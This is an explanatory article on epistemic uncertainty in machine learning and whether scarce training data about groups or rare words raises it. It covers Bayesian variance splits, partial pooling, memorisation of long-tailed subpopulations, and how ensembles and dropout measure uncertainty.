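# Underrepresented Groups and Rare Words as Sources of Epistemic Uncertainty in Trained Models

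## What epistemic uncertainty is and why missing data should raise it

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. In machine learning, the term applies mainly to predictions about cases that a model's training data hardly covered. A trained model returns an answer for any input, even when nothing in its training data is relevant, and engineers would like a number that shows when this is happening.

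Amazon Web Services (AWS) attributes epistemic uncertainty largely to a lack of training data and expects it to fall as the training set grows. Its page *Epistemic uncertainty*, part of the guide for data scientists *Quantifying uncertainty in deep learning systems* (Davis, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), gives the two standard examples: minority groups with too few faces in a facial recognition dataset, and rare words in language modelling. AWS adds that high epistemic uncertainty might go with erroneous predictions or with outliers.

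That is a plausible story, and parts of it follow from elementary probability. Other parts need evidence. Telling them apart takes some machinery.

### What training does

A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. A face classifier takes in the pixel values of a photograph and returns, say, a probability that the person shown is an adult. Training sets the parameters. In the standard setting, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe it, the learner starts with a stock of candidate formulas, called hypotheses, and a list of N examples with known answers. A loss function ℓ scores how bad each prediction is, and the learner looks for the hypothesis h with the lowest average loss on the examples:

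R_emp(h) = (1/N) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(x_N), y_N)]

Here x₁ is the first photograph and y₁ is its recorded answer. The model's user cares about the loss on future photographs, and the average loss on old ones only estimates that. So the hypothesis that does best on the examples will normally differ from the one that would do best in use, and how much they differ depends heavily on the amount and quality of the data.

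Many models return probabilities instead of single answers. A language model returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of text the model reads and writes, and each may be a whole word or part of one. A predicted probability of 0.9 means that about nine in ten of the cases given that probability should turn out positive.

A model's predicted probability does not measure how much evidence supports it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin that someone knows to be fair with a coin about which they know nothing, so that every bias is equally likely. The probability of heads is 1/2 in both cases. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, trace the problem to training, which keeps one hypothesis and discards the rest. If the discarded hypotheses would have given quite different answers for some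 photograph, the final prediction does not show it. Even a prediction with a high probability can be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of EfficientNet, an image classifier that wrongly labelled a test picture "stone wall" with a probability of 87.63%.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. The toss of a fair coin is the textbook case, since a million recorded tosses do not help with the next one. For the epistemic kind Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone with no Swahili has the same two options as with the coin, and may be just as unsure between them, but a dictionary ends the matter. (The word is also a fair specimen of a rare word for a model that has read mostly English.)

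The terms "epistemic" and "aleatory" came to machine learning from engineering risk analysis. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Deep learning adopted a version that leaves out the modeller. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model "which can be explained away given enough data". In practice, according to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), the term usually refers to uncertainty about the parameters after training.

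To put numbers on the two kinds, one has to keep the hypotheses that training would throw away. Bayesian statistics does this with a probability distribution over them. The distribution before any data is the prior; the distribution after the data is the posterior. Write θ for whatever is unknown about the model and Y for the outcome to predict. The law of total variance then splits the variance of Y in two:

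Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the noise that would remain if θ were known, averaged over the posterior. The second term, the epistemic part, is the spread among the predictions that different values of θ give. AWS's *Decomposing uncertainty* gives the same split for neural networks, with the average of the predicted variances as the aleatoric term and the variance of the predicted means as the epistemic term.

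For a yes-or-no outcome, θ can simply be the rate of positives, and the law becomes the formula that Sale and colleagues use:

Var(Y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The proof starts from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is E[θ] − E[θ]². Subtracting E[θ²] from the first term and adding it to the second gives the two parts, E[θ] − E[θ²] and E[θ²] − E[θ]².

### Two groups with the same record

Suppose a model must predict whether the person in a photograph is an adult, and the only thing it has to go on is which of two groups the person belongs to. The training data hold 10,000 people from group A, of whom 9,000 are adults, and ten people from group B, of whom nine are. Suppose also that before seeing any data every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, separately for each group. (Partial pooling, which lets a small group borrow from what the data show about everyone else, drops the word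 "separately".)

With this uniform prior, s positives in n cases give a posterior with mean m = (s + 1)/(n + 2) and variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3). The last row of the table adds a group with no cases.

| | Group A | Group B | Group with no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives / cases | 9,000 / 10,000 | 9 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Posterior mean of the rate | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.500 |
| Posterior standard deviation of the rate | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
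| Total variance of the next outcome | 0.090 | 0.139 | 0.250 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.167 |
| Epistemic part | 0.000009 | 0.011 | 0.083 |

Both groups have a record of 90%, so a model that reported raw frequencies would output 0.9 for each, even though their posteriors differ greatly. A's rate almost certainly lies between 0.894 and 0.906, while a 95% interval for B runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. The epistemic part of the variance is more than a thousand times larger for B.

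B is underrepresented here in absolute terms, meaning it has few examples. The formula contains n but no term for the group's share of the dataset or population. With ten thousand people from B, the group's standard deviation would fall to about 0.003, even in a dataset of ten million.

Even for B, though, most of the variance is aleatoric. The epistemic share under this prior is always 1/(n + 3), which is one thirteenth for B and reaches its maximum of one third when there are no data. Total uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to missing knowledge. A group with a true rate of 50% and a million cases has a total variance of 0.25, well above B's 0.139, even though there is almost nothing left to learn about its rate.

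The aleatoric figure for B is also an estimate, and scarce data make it a rough one. If B's true rate is 0.9, the irreducible variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whereas the table has 0.128. More data would then bring the total down from 0.139 to about 0.09, a fall of 0.049, although only 0.011 of the total was classed as epistemic. The arithmetic is correct, but 0.128 is an average over all the rates that B might have, including rates such as 0.7 where outcomes are noisier, so it can be too high or too low for any one true rate.

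Trained networks roughly follow the expected pattern. Kendall and Gal trained a network to estimate distances from single photographs, using a quarter, then half, then all of a dataset with 400 training images. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance barely moved (0.506, 0.521, 0.485). The typical error fell from 5.76 to 3.87. In a second task, labelling the parts of street scenes, epistemic uncertainty again fell at each step, but aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.106 to 0.156 and then fell to 0.111, so the paper's description of it as "approximately constant" is generous. They shrank whole datasets, not one group within a dataset. Their evidence on rare things is an observation from an example image, where the network's epistemic uncertainty was higher on people, who were rare in the training set.

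### A better camera

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on choices made before training began. Suppose a photograph of a face is too dark to show whether the person is seventeen or thirty. A million more photographs from the same camera in the same light would leave this one just as hard to judge. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric, and AWS's *Aleatoric uncertainty* lists low-resolution images among its examples. But a camera that works better in poor light would show the lines around the person's eyes, removing uncertainty that more data from the first camera could not.

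Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap along a single measured feature but separate when a second feature is added. Adding the feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more examples. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty only have meaning relative to a setting, which consists of the inputs, the possible outcomes, the candidate hypotheses and the process that produces the data. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who argue that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

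If a camera exposes the faces of an underrepresented group worse than other faces, the extra uncertainty about that group is aleatoric as long as the same camera is used. Taking more photographs of the group with that camera will not remove this uncertainty, though the shortage of data may be the first thing people notice.

More data may not reduce epistemic uncertainty if it comes from the wrong source. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where every label is a fair coin toss. In the second, every label equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, which has no effect on anything in the first. The uncertainty about a label in the second region stays at one bit however many training examples are added from the first, because none of them carries any information about the hidden bit. A single example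 from the second region removes the uncertainty entirely.

Taken literally, the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both cover this case, since the uncertainty would vanish for someone who knew the bit but remains however much data of the same kind is collected. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere reduces. It is sensible to keep calling the third kind epistemic, because better data would remove it, and to ask which data any proposed remedy would add.

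The same problem appears in a milder form for a group that is merely rare. Young lets the training data come from the second region with a small probability η and shows that n examples help very little unless η is at least about 1/n. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a group, a thousand more people from the same source have about a 90% chance of including nobody from it. Kendall and Gal found an example of the problem when they tested their street-scene networks on photographs of indoor rooms. The measured epistemic uncertainty was 10.9 after training on a quarter of the street data and 11.8 after training on all of it.

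### The chain from scarce data to unfair errors

The Amazon guidance covers a good deal of ground in a few sentences. With the conclusion that people usually draw from it, the argument has five steps:

1. A group or a word is scarce in the training data.
2. Scarcity leaves the right prediction undetermined: hypotheses that fit the data about equally well disagree about that group or word.
3. Some method can measure this ignorance as epistemic uncertainty.
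4. Predictions made in ignorance are wrong more often.
5. The errors fall unfairly on particular people.

AWS asserts the first three, hedges the fourth with a "might", and does not state the fifth. Kendall and Gal address the fifth. They open with an image classifier that labelled two African Americans as gorillas, and suggest that the system might have avoided the disaster if it could have assigned high uncertainty to its mistake. They do not test this suggestion or show that a shortage of training images caused the error.

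The two-group example supports steps 2 and 3 under its own assumptions, but it gives much less support to step 4. Suppose the model must answer either "adult" or "not adult", and B's true rate of adults is 90%, like A's. The best guess is "adult" for everyone, which is wrong for 10% of each group, even though B's rate is far less certain. Not knowing B's rate lowers accuracy when the true rate could change the best answer, which here requires that most people in B are not adults. The posterior probability of that is 12/2,048, or about 0.6%. If the data for B had been two adults in three cases instead of nine in ten, it would be 31%. So whether step 4 holds depends on how close the decision was to begin with, as well as on how much data there is.

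### Real ignorance and the number a method reports

Step 3 does not distinguish a model's real ignorance about a group from its measured epistemic uncertainty. Real ignorance is the extent to which the available evidence leaves the right prediction open, while measured epistemic uncertainty is the number that a particular method produces. The two match in the two-group example because we stipulated that its assumptions are true, but they can easily differ elsewhere. For example, if we copy each of B's ten records a hundred times, the data contain 900 positives in 1,000 cases. The same formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.0095 instead of 0.10, although the copies add no information about B.

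No one can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so existing methods approximate it, for instance by training an ensemble (several models trained separately on the same task) and measuring how much the models disagree. Researchers also haven't agreed on which quantity these methods should approximate. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty*, find the term "epistemic uncertainty" applied to measures of variance, of information and of how thinly the training data cover a region. They blame the two-way distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which they think has too few categories for all the concepts researchers need. Others defend the distinction. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, quote one reply, that the alleged failures are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Someone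 who reads that a model's epistemic uncertainty is 0.2 therefore needs to know which quantity was measured.

Disagreement within an ensemble also fails to capture some ignorance. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, point out that an ensemble measures conflict only among the hypotheses it contains and does not account for those it lacks. If every member has learned the same wrong rule for a group, they agree, and the reported epistemic uncertainty is low.

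Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in a position paper on epistemic uncertainty estimation, show that a model's epistemic uncertainty estimate can be low where the model most needs more data. They generated artificial data in which one stretch of the input range had almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. Under their sampling distribution, this stretch covers two fifths of the range but receives under a fifth of the examples. An ensemble of networks got the curve wrong there, and its systematic error was counted as noise in the data. The aleatoric estimate was therefore too high, while the epistemic estimate stayed low. An engineer who trusted these estimates would have decided that collecting more data in that stretch was pointless.

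## When a small number of examples leaves a model ignorant about a group

According to step 2 of the chain, having few examples leaves the right prediction undetermined. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) gives a common version of this idea: a model's uncertainty may be comparatively high for groups that past decisions excluded, and should fall as the model gains data about "similar applicants". How many examples a group needs depends on how similar its members are to other people in the data. Ten may be more than enough if they resemble everybody else, but far too few if they resemble nobody.

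### Count, share and coverage

A group can be underrepresented because it has few examples (a small count), makes up little of the dataset (a small share), or has examples that miss much of the variety among its members (poor coverage).

A group with a small share of one dataset can have more examples than a group with a large share of another. One per cent of 100 million examples is a million, whereas half of 100 is only 50. If nine in ten members of each group are adults, an estimate of that rate has a standard deviation of 0.0003 with a million examples and about 0.04 with 50. So we know the rate about 140 times more precisely for the group with the 1% share. That group may still be underrepresented if, say, it makes up a tenth of the people the model serves. Its share of those people affects how many of them an error would reach.

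A model would learn little about how a group's members look at different ages, even from a million photographs, if they all showed students in the same studio. Neither the number of photographs nor the group's share of the training data would show this lack of coverage.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a model's error on a group g depends on the make-up of the training set:

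error on g ≈ a × n_g^(−p) + b × n^(−q) + c

Here n_g is the group's count and n is the size of the whole training set. The first term represents what a model can learn only from the group itself, the second represents what it can learn from examples of any group, and c is the error that remains however large the dataset is. The group's share of the dataset has no term of its own, but in a dataset of fixed size, a smaller share means a smaller count. An experiment that varies only the share therefore cannot separate their effects. Rolf and colleagues added runs that varied both n_g and n.

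Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, and the balance between the terms varied greatly. In one task, a network sorted pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they move by air or by land. Almost all of the fitted improvement came from the number of examples in the group itself, and doubling the pictures of animals would cut the fitted error on animals by more than a quarter. Another task was to predict from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. For women the exponent p was only 0.018, so doubling their number would shrink the own-group term by about 1%. The census model had no column for sex, which may be why it had so little to learn about women separately. The researchers warn that a range of constants fits the data, so these figures are rough.

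### When a small share matters anyway

The formula assumes that a model can fit a group once it has enough examples. But ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a group with 1% of the examples has only 1% of the weight in that average. This does no harm when the model can treat the group separately; otherwise, training mostly fits the majority.

In an extreme case, a model must return the same number for everyone. If the right answer is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and the loss is squared error, the best number is B's share of the data. If B has 1% of 100 million examples, the model returns 0.01 and is off by 0.99 for every member of B. If B has half of 100 examples, it returns about 0.5. The model is therefore more accurate for B when trained on 50 examples of B than on a million, and the larger dataset also makes the wrong answer look extremely precise.

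Real models are more flexible than this, but they can fail in a similar way. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes how models trained to minimize average loss learn patterns that hold for most of a class but not for its minority groups. A model that relies on such a pattern makes wrong predictions for those groups.

A group's share of the training data also matters because a model's capacity is limited. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether language models could complete sentences about each person's birthplace, employer and other details. In one run, 320,000 biographies made up a fifth of the text, so each person accounted for less than a millionth of it. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times in training, but a model with 70 million parameters still got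 almost nothing right. Its accuracy began to rise once biographies made up more than about 30% of the text.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, and training fills it with the information that lowers the average loss most, so facts that appear too rarely are left out. In another experiment, they removed three quarters of 1.28 million biographies and repeated the rest more often, which raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5%.

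This is a different kind of ignorance from the one in step 2. The training text stated each birthplace thousands of times, so a reader with access to it could have answered every question. More text in the same proportions would hardly have helped, but a bigger model would have. Once models passed a critical size, they went from learning almost none of the 320,000 biographies to learning most of them. In a further test, doubling a model's size cut how often a fact had to appear to be learned by slightly more than half. A group's share of the training text should therefore matter least for the largest models.

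A group's share of the population can also matter before training starts, if engineers discard rare features. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) examines a rule that keeps a feature only if enough of the whole population reports it. With a 2% cut-off, a feature found only in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population is kept only if at least 40% of that subgroup has it. The majority subgroup kept 93.5% of its features on average, and a small subgroup kept 70.8%. Keeping every feature didn't solve the problem either, because accuracy with all 539 was only 0.688 and rose at first as rare features were removed. For a model without the discarded features, whatever they would have explained counts as aleatoric uncertainty, as with the camera that works badly in the dark.

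### A small group that follows the common rule

Linear regression shows how count and coverage combine. It predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of a case's features x, and the outcome also contains noise with variance σ². Let X be the table of training features, with one row per example. Least squares estimates the weights with variance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the prediction for a new case has variance

σ²xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

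If σ² is known and the prior on the weights is flat, this is also the posterior variance of the predicted mean, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Noise in the outcome adds further variance.

XᵀX grows as data accumulate, and it grows fastest in the directions in which the training features vary most. A case is therefore uncertain if its features are unusual compared with those in the training data. With a single feature and an intercept, the formula becomes

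σ² × [1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where x̄ is the average of the feature in the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 people, the noise variance is 1 and the feature has a standard deviation of 1. The variance is then 0.001 for someone with an average value of the feature and 0.010 for someone three standard deviations away.

The formula doesn't include a person's group unless the modeller makes it a feature. If ten of the 1,000 people belong to group B, and their features are like everyone else's, predictions for B are as certain as predictions for A. The same would be true if the data contained nobody from B. So predictions for a small group need not be uncertain if it follows the same rule as the majority. But a model built on the assumption that both groups follow the same rule will give low uncertainty whether or not they do.

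If the modeller adds a column for group, B can have a higher or lower level than A with the same slope. The variance for a typical member of B then rises from 0.001 to 1/10, even though the outcome data haven't changed, because only ten people provide information about B's level. Rolf and colleagues derive the same 1/n_g term for this model. In their experiments, adding group attributes to the features could make errors rise more steeply for groups with very small shares.

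Coverage matters if the model also fits a separate slope for B. With ten members whose features are as spread out as the population's, the variance one unit away from B's average is 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. If the ten are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is 1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1, even though B's count and share have not changed. It would take about a thousand such near-identical people to bring the variance there as low as twenty varied ones would.

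Correlated features also create gaps in coverage. If the 1,000 people belonged to two equally large groups and lived in two districts, with 95% of each group in its own district, a regression on both group and district would have a prediction variance of 0.002 for people who live where most of their group lives and 0.021 for those who don't. Predictions for people who live outside their group's district are more uncertain, even though neither group is small, because the data contain few people whose outcomes could separate the effect of group from the effect of district.

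Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, found a related effect in the uncertainty of an unfairness measure. They fitted regressions with a limit on unfairness, measured as the part of a model's explained variance that comes from sensitive attributes such as race or sex. In simulated data, raising the correlation between the sensitive attributes and the other predictors from 0.1 to 0.3, with the same limit and sample size, widened the posterior of the unfairness measure, and some of it lay as much as 50% above the limit. Larger samples made it narrower. Panero and colleagues suspect that the limit forces the model to discard more of the useful signal when this correlation is higher, and that the discarded signal adds to the noise.

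Panero and colleagues' result concerns uncertainty about how fair a model is, and is little evidence about whether predictions for a small group are uncertain. It does give a reason to be cautious about narrow intervals. Penalizing unfairness may reduce the uncertainty in some of a model's parameters, but somebody has to choose the penalty, and they conclude that overall uncertainty moves from estimating the model to selecting it.

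### Partial pooling

A regression with no column for group treats B as identical to everyone else, and one with separate parameters for B learns about them only from B. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, in which a small group borrows from the others. In the standard version, which Hoff (2022) sets out in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, the true means of the groups scatter around an overall mean φ with variance τ². If a group's own average is z, with sampling variance s², the estimate of its true mean is

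(φ/τ² + z/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

and the posterior variance is 1/(1/τ² + 1/s²). Each source of information has a weight equal to one over its variance.

Suppose individual outcomes have a noise variance of 1, the variance between groups is 0.04, and a group has four examples. The group's average has a variance of 1/4 = 0.25, so its weight is 1/0.25 = 4. The overall mean has a weight of 1/0.04 = 25. Pooling therefore reduces the variance from 0.25 to 1/29, or about 0.034, and the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.19. But only 4/29 of the weight, about 14%, goes to the group's own data.

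If the group's true mean is 0.5 above the overall mean, the estimate moves on average only 14% of the way towards it and ends up about 0.43 too low, an error more than twice the stated standard deviation. Both the error and the overconfidence come from the model's built-in assumption that the group resembles the others. The table gives the same calculation for other counts.

| Examples from the group | Weight on its own data | Stated standard deviation | Average shortfall if the group differs by 0.5 | How often the 95% interval contains the true mean |
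|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.19 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 25 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 83% |
| 400 | 94% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 91% |

The stated uncertainty is almost the same for a group with no examples as for one with four. Nearly all of it comes from the 0.04 figure, which describes how much groups differ in general. Someone who used large standard deviations to find underrepresented groups would hardly notice the difference between a group with no data and one with some.

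Pooling still gives the better estimate here. The typical error for this group is about 0.44 with pooling and 0.5 without it, and pooling becomes the worse choice only if the group differs from the overall mean by more than about 0.57. However, the stated uncertainty for this group is wrong. If the assumption about the spread of group means is correct, the 95% intervals still contain the true value for 95% of groups overall. Only about one group in 80 would differ from the overall mean by 0.5 or more, and near-perfect coverage of ordinary groups offsets the failures.

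Hoff shows that the chance of an interval containing the truth can approach zero for a group far enough from the rest, even if the average across groups is good, and points out that these may be the groups of most concern, such as counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) explains that an interval's reliability depends on how far the group's true value lies from its predicted value, which the data do not directly reveal. An analyst therefore cannot simply look up which groups have unreliable intervals.

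*Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* accepts some failures of this sort in exchange for shorter intervals. Hoff describes an alternative that uses the other groups' data to shorten intervals on average while keeping exactly 95% coverage for each group, if outcomes within each group are normally distributed. For radon measurements from 916 households in 82 Minnesota counties, these intervals were shorter in 77 counties than intervals based only on the county's own data.

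A neural network's predictions for small groups also draw on data from large ones, since all groups share most of the parameters. But the counterpart to the 0.04 is usually implicit, so nobody can check whether it suits a particular group.

### Subpopulations that appear once

The examples so far describe a group by one average or one straight line. Vitaly Feldman's theory of long-tailed data covers more varied groups. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class in a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so their frequencies have a long tail. These subpopulations needn't match any category people would name, and a single demographic group may contain thousands of them.

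In the simplest version, all members of a subpopulation have the same label, and the labels of other subpopulations are little help in guessing it. A model has to guess the label until it sees an example from the subpopulation, and it can then learn the label by memorising that one example. Feldman counts a label as memorised if a model trained on the whole dataset predicts it, but a model trained without that example probably would not.

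This sounds easy, but some examples are not worth memorising. A picture unlike any other among n training examples may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, so that more pictures like it will turn up in use. It may also come from a subpopulation so rare that nothing like it will appear again, and its label may even be a mistake. A single example doesn't show which. To get the benefit of the useful ones, a model has to memorise the useless ones as well. (Singletons, the words and facts that appear exactly once in a text, raise the same problem for language models.)

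Feldman works out what it costs not to memorise. Write α for the frequency of a subpopulation. Among subpopulations that have appeared exactly once, the expected frequency is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

with the averages taken over the prior distribution of frequencies. (This τ₁ has nothing to do with the τ² of partial pooling.) Each such example that a model gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to its error rate. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points.

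Feldman also compares the effect of fewer examples with that of more variety, again for ten classes. The last column shows the extra error when seeing an example can raise the probability of its correct label by at most one half.

| Subpopulations | Examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error with limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
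| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

Having five times as many subpopulations increases a model's errors on a group nearly as much as having a fifth of the examples. Even if two groups each had 50,000 examples, half of the dataset, the best possible model could still make about six times as many errors on the more varied one. Methods that limit memorisation, including some that protect privacy or make models smaller, also reduce accuracy about twice as much for the more varied group.

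These results support step 2, but only under assumptions that differ sharply from those of the regression without a group column. In that regression, the majority's data could provide all the information the model needed about a group it had never seen, whereas in Feldman's model they may provide none. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that rare subpopulations must together make up a fairly large part of the data, perhaps 5–10%, and that few labels can be wrong.

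Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the training pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared models trained on a given picture with models trained without it. For about 32% of the pictures, training on the picture raised the chance that a model labelled it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. On visual inspection, these pictures were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and labelling mistakes, as the theory predicts. Removing all of them from the training data lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size.

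Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images that depended on particular memorised pictures, 1,298 of them strongly on only one. The test image and the memorised picture usually looked alike, which is good evidence that the mechanism exists. Still, 1,462 images are less than 3% of the test set, and the gap between 3.4 and 2.6 points is small, so most of the accuracy on ImageNet does not depend on single examples. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with many examples per class and little variety.

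## How epistemic uncertainty is measured and whether small groups show more of it

Ordinary training keeps only one model, which leaves no others to compare it with. Step 3 of the chain, that some method can measure a model's epistemic uncertainty, therefore usually requires several models that fit the data about equally well and a formula that turns the differences between their predictions into a number.

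Many writers assume that small groups have higher epistemic uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists as a general property that classes with fewer training examples have more of it. One illustration is a classifier trained on one cat and 100 dogs, which gives cats low probabilities. But those are the output probabilities of one model, and a low probability of "cat" is reasonable for an unclear picture if only one animal in 101 is a cat. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the reverse inference, from high epistemic uncertainty for a subgroup to too few training examples of it, but neither inference is safe.

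### Obtaining several models

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight (a parameter that multiplies one of the signals inside the network) has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the weights:

P(weights | data) = P(data | weights) × P(weights) / P(data)

The product in the numerator is easy to compute for any one set of weights. P(data) adds up that product over every possible set, which nobody can do for a network with millions of weights. Bayes by Backprop, a 2015 method, avoids this sum by giving each weight a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, with its own mean and standard deviation. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring the combined distribution as close as possible to the posterior. To make a prediction, an engineer draws a value for every weight, runs the input through the network and records the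 probability. Doing this ten times with fresh draws gives the predictions of ten models.

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples weights from the posterior instead of approximating it with simple curves. It moves through the possible weights in partly random steps, spends most of its time where the posterior is high, and saves some of the weights it visits. This is more accurate in principle but slow for large networks.

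Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal signals at each training step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 100 times, and treat each run as the prediction of a slightly different model.

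Engineers build an ensemble by training the same network several times, often five, from different random starting weights, so each run ends at a different solution. The solutions' predictions should agree where the training data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere.

An exact posterior widens when a group has few examples, but these substitutes may not. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the models in a standard ensemble all learn from the same data, so they differ only through the randomness of training. Their disagreement therefore leaves out how much the model would have changed with a different sample of people, which can be most of the epistemic uncertainty for a small group. Take the regression with a separate level for group B and only ten people from B. The variance of B's estimated level is 1/10, because ten other people could have had quite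 a different average. But least squares has a single solution, which five training runs on the same data would all reach, so the ensemble's measured epistemic uncertainty is zero for B and for everyone else.

Training a deep network can lead to many different solutions, and in that paper's experiments the randomness of training appeared to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty. Bootstrapping, which trains each ensemble member on a random resample of the data, would capture the rest.

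Dropout has a similar weakness. If a connection has weight w and input x, switching it off with probability p gives its output a variance of p(1 − p)w²x². The number of training examples affects this variance only through w. That effect can be large, since the figures from Kendall and Gal that fell as the dataset grew came from Monte Carlo dropout.

Measures of epistemic uncertainty do not always fall as training data increases. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Above about 1,000 training images, measured uncertainty fell as they added data, as it should. Below 1,000 it rose, so models trained on the fewest images appeared more certain than models trained on somewhat more. In that range, measured uncertainty also stopped distinguishing correct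 predictions from wrong ones.

In further tests with simpler networks, both ensembles and dropout estimated low epistemic uncertainty for large models trained on little data, where theory predicts a peak. Some of these models had lower epistemic uncertainty on photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than on the kinds of picture they were trained to classify. Fellaji and Pennerath did not find the cause, but their results show that a low estimate does not prove a model was trained on enough data. They shrank whole datasets, so a small group inside a large dataset may behave differently.

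### Turning disagreement into a number

The variance split from the two-group example works for any collection of models: the spread of their predictions is the epistemic part. For classifiers, researchers more often use entropy. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The entropy split is then

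epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and its aleatoric part is the average of the individual models' entropies. Three cases with two models each illustrate this decomposition.

| Predictions of the two models | Average prediction | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part (bits) | Epistemic part (bits) |
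|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Epistemic uncertainty is the information the true answer would give about which model is right. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, a "yes" multiplies the odds favouring the first model by nine. If both give 0.5, the answer favours neither, so epistemic uncertainty is zero. That is sensible for a fair coin, but it is also zero when two networks return 0.5 because they have learned nothing about a group. If both give 0.99, it is zero whether they are right or have learned the same mistake.

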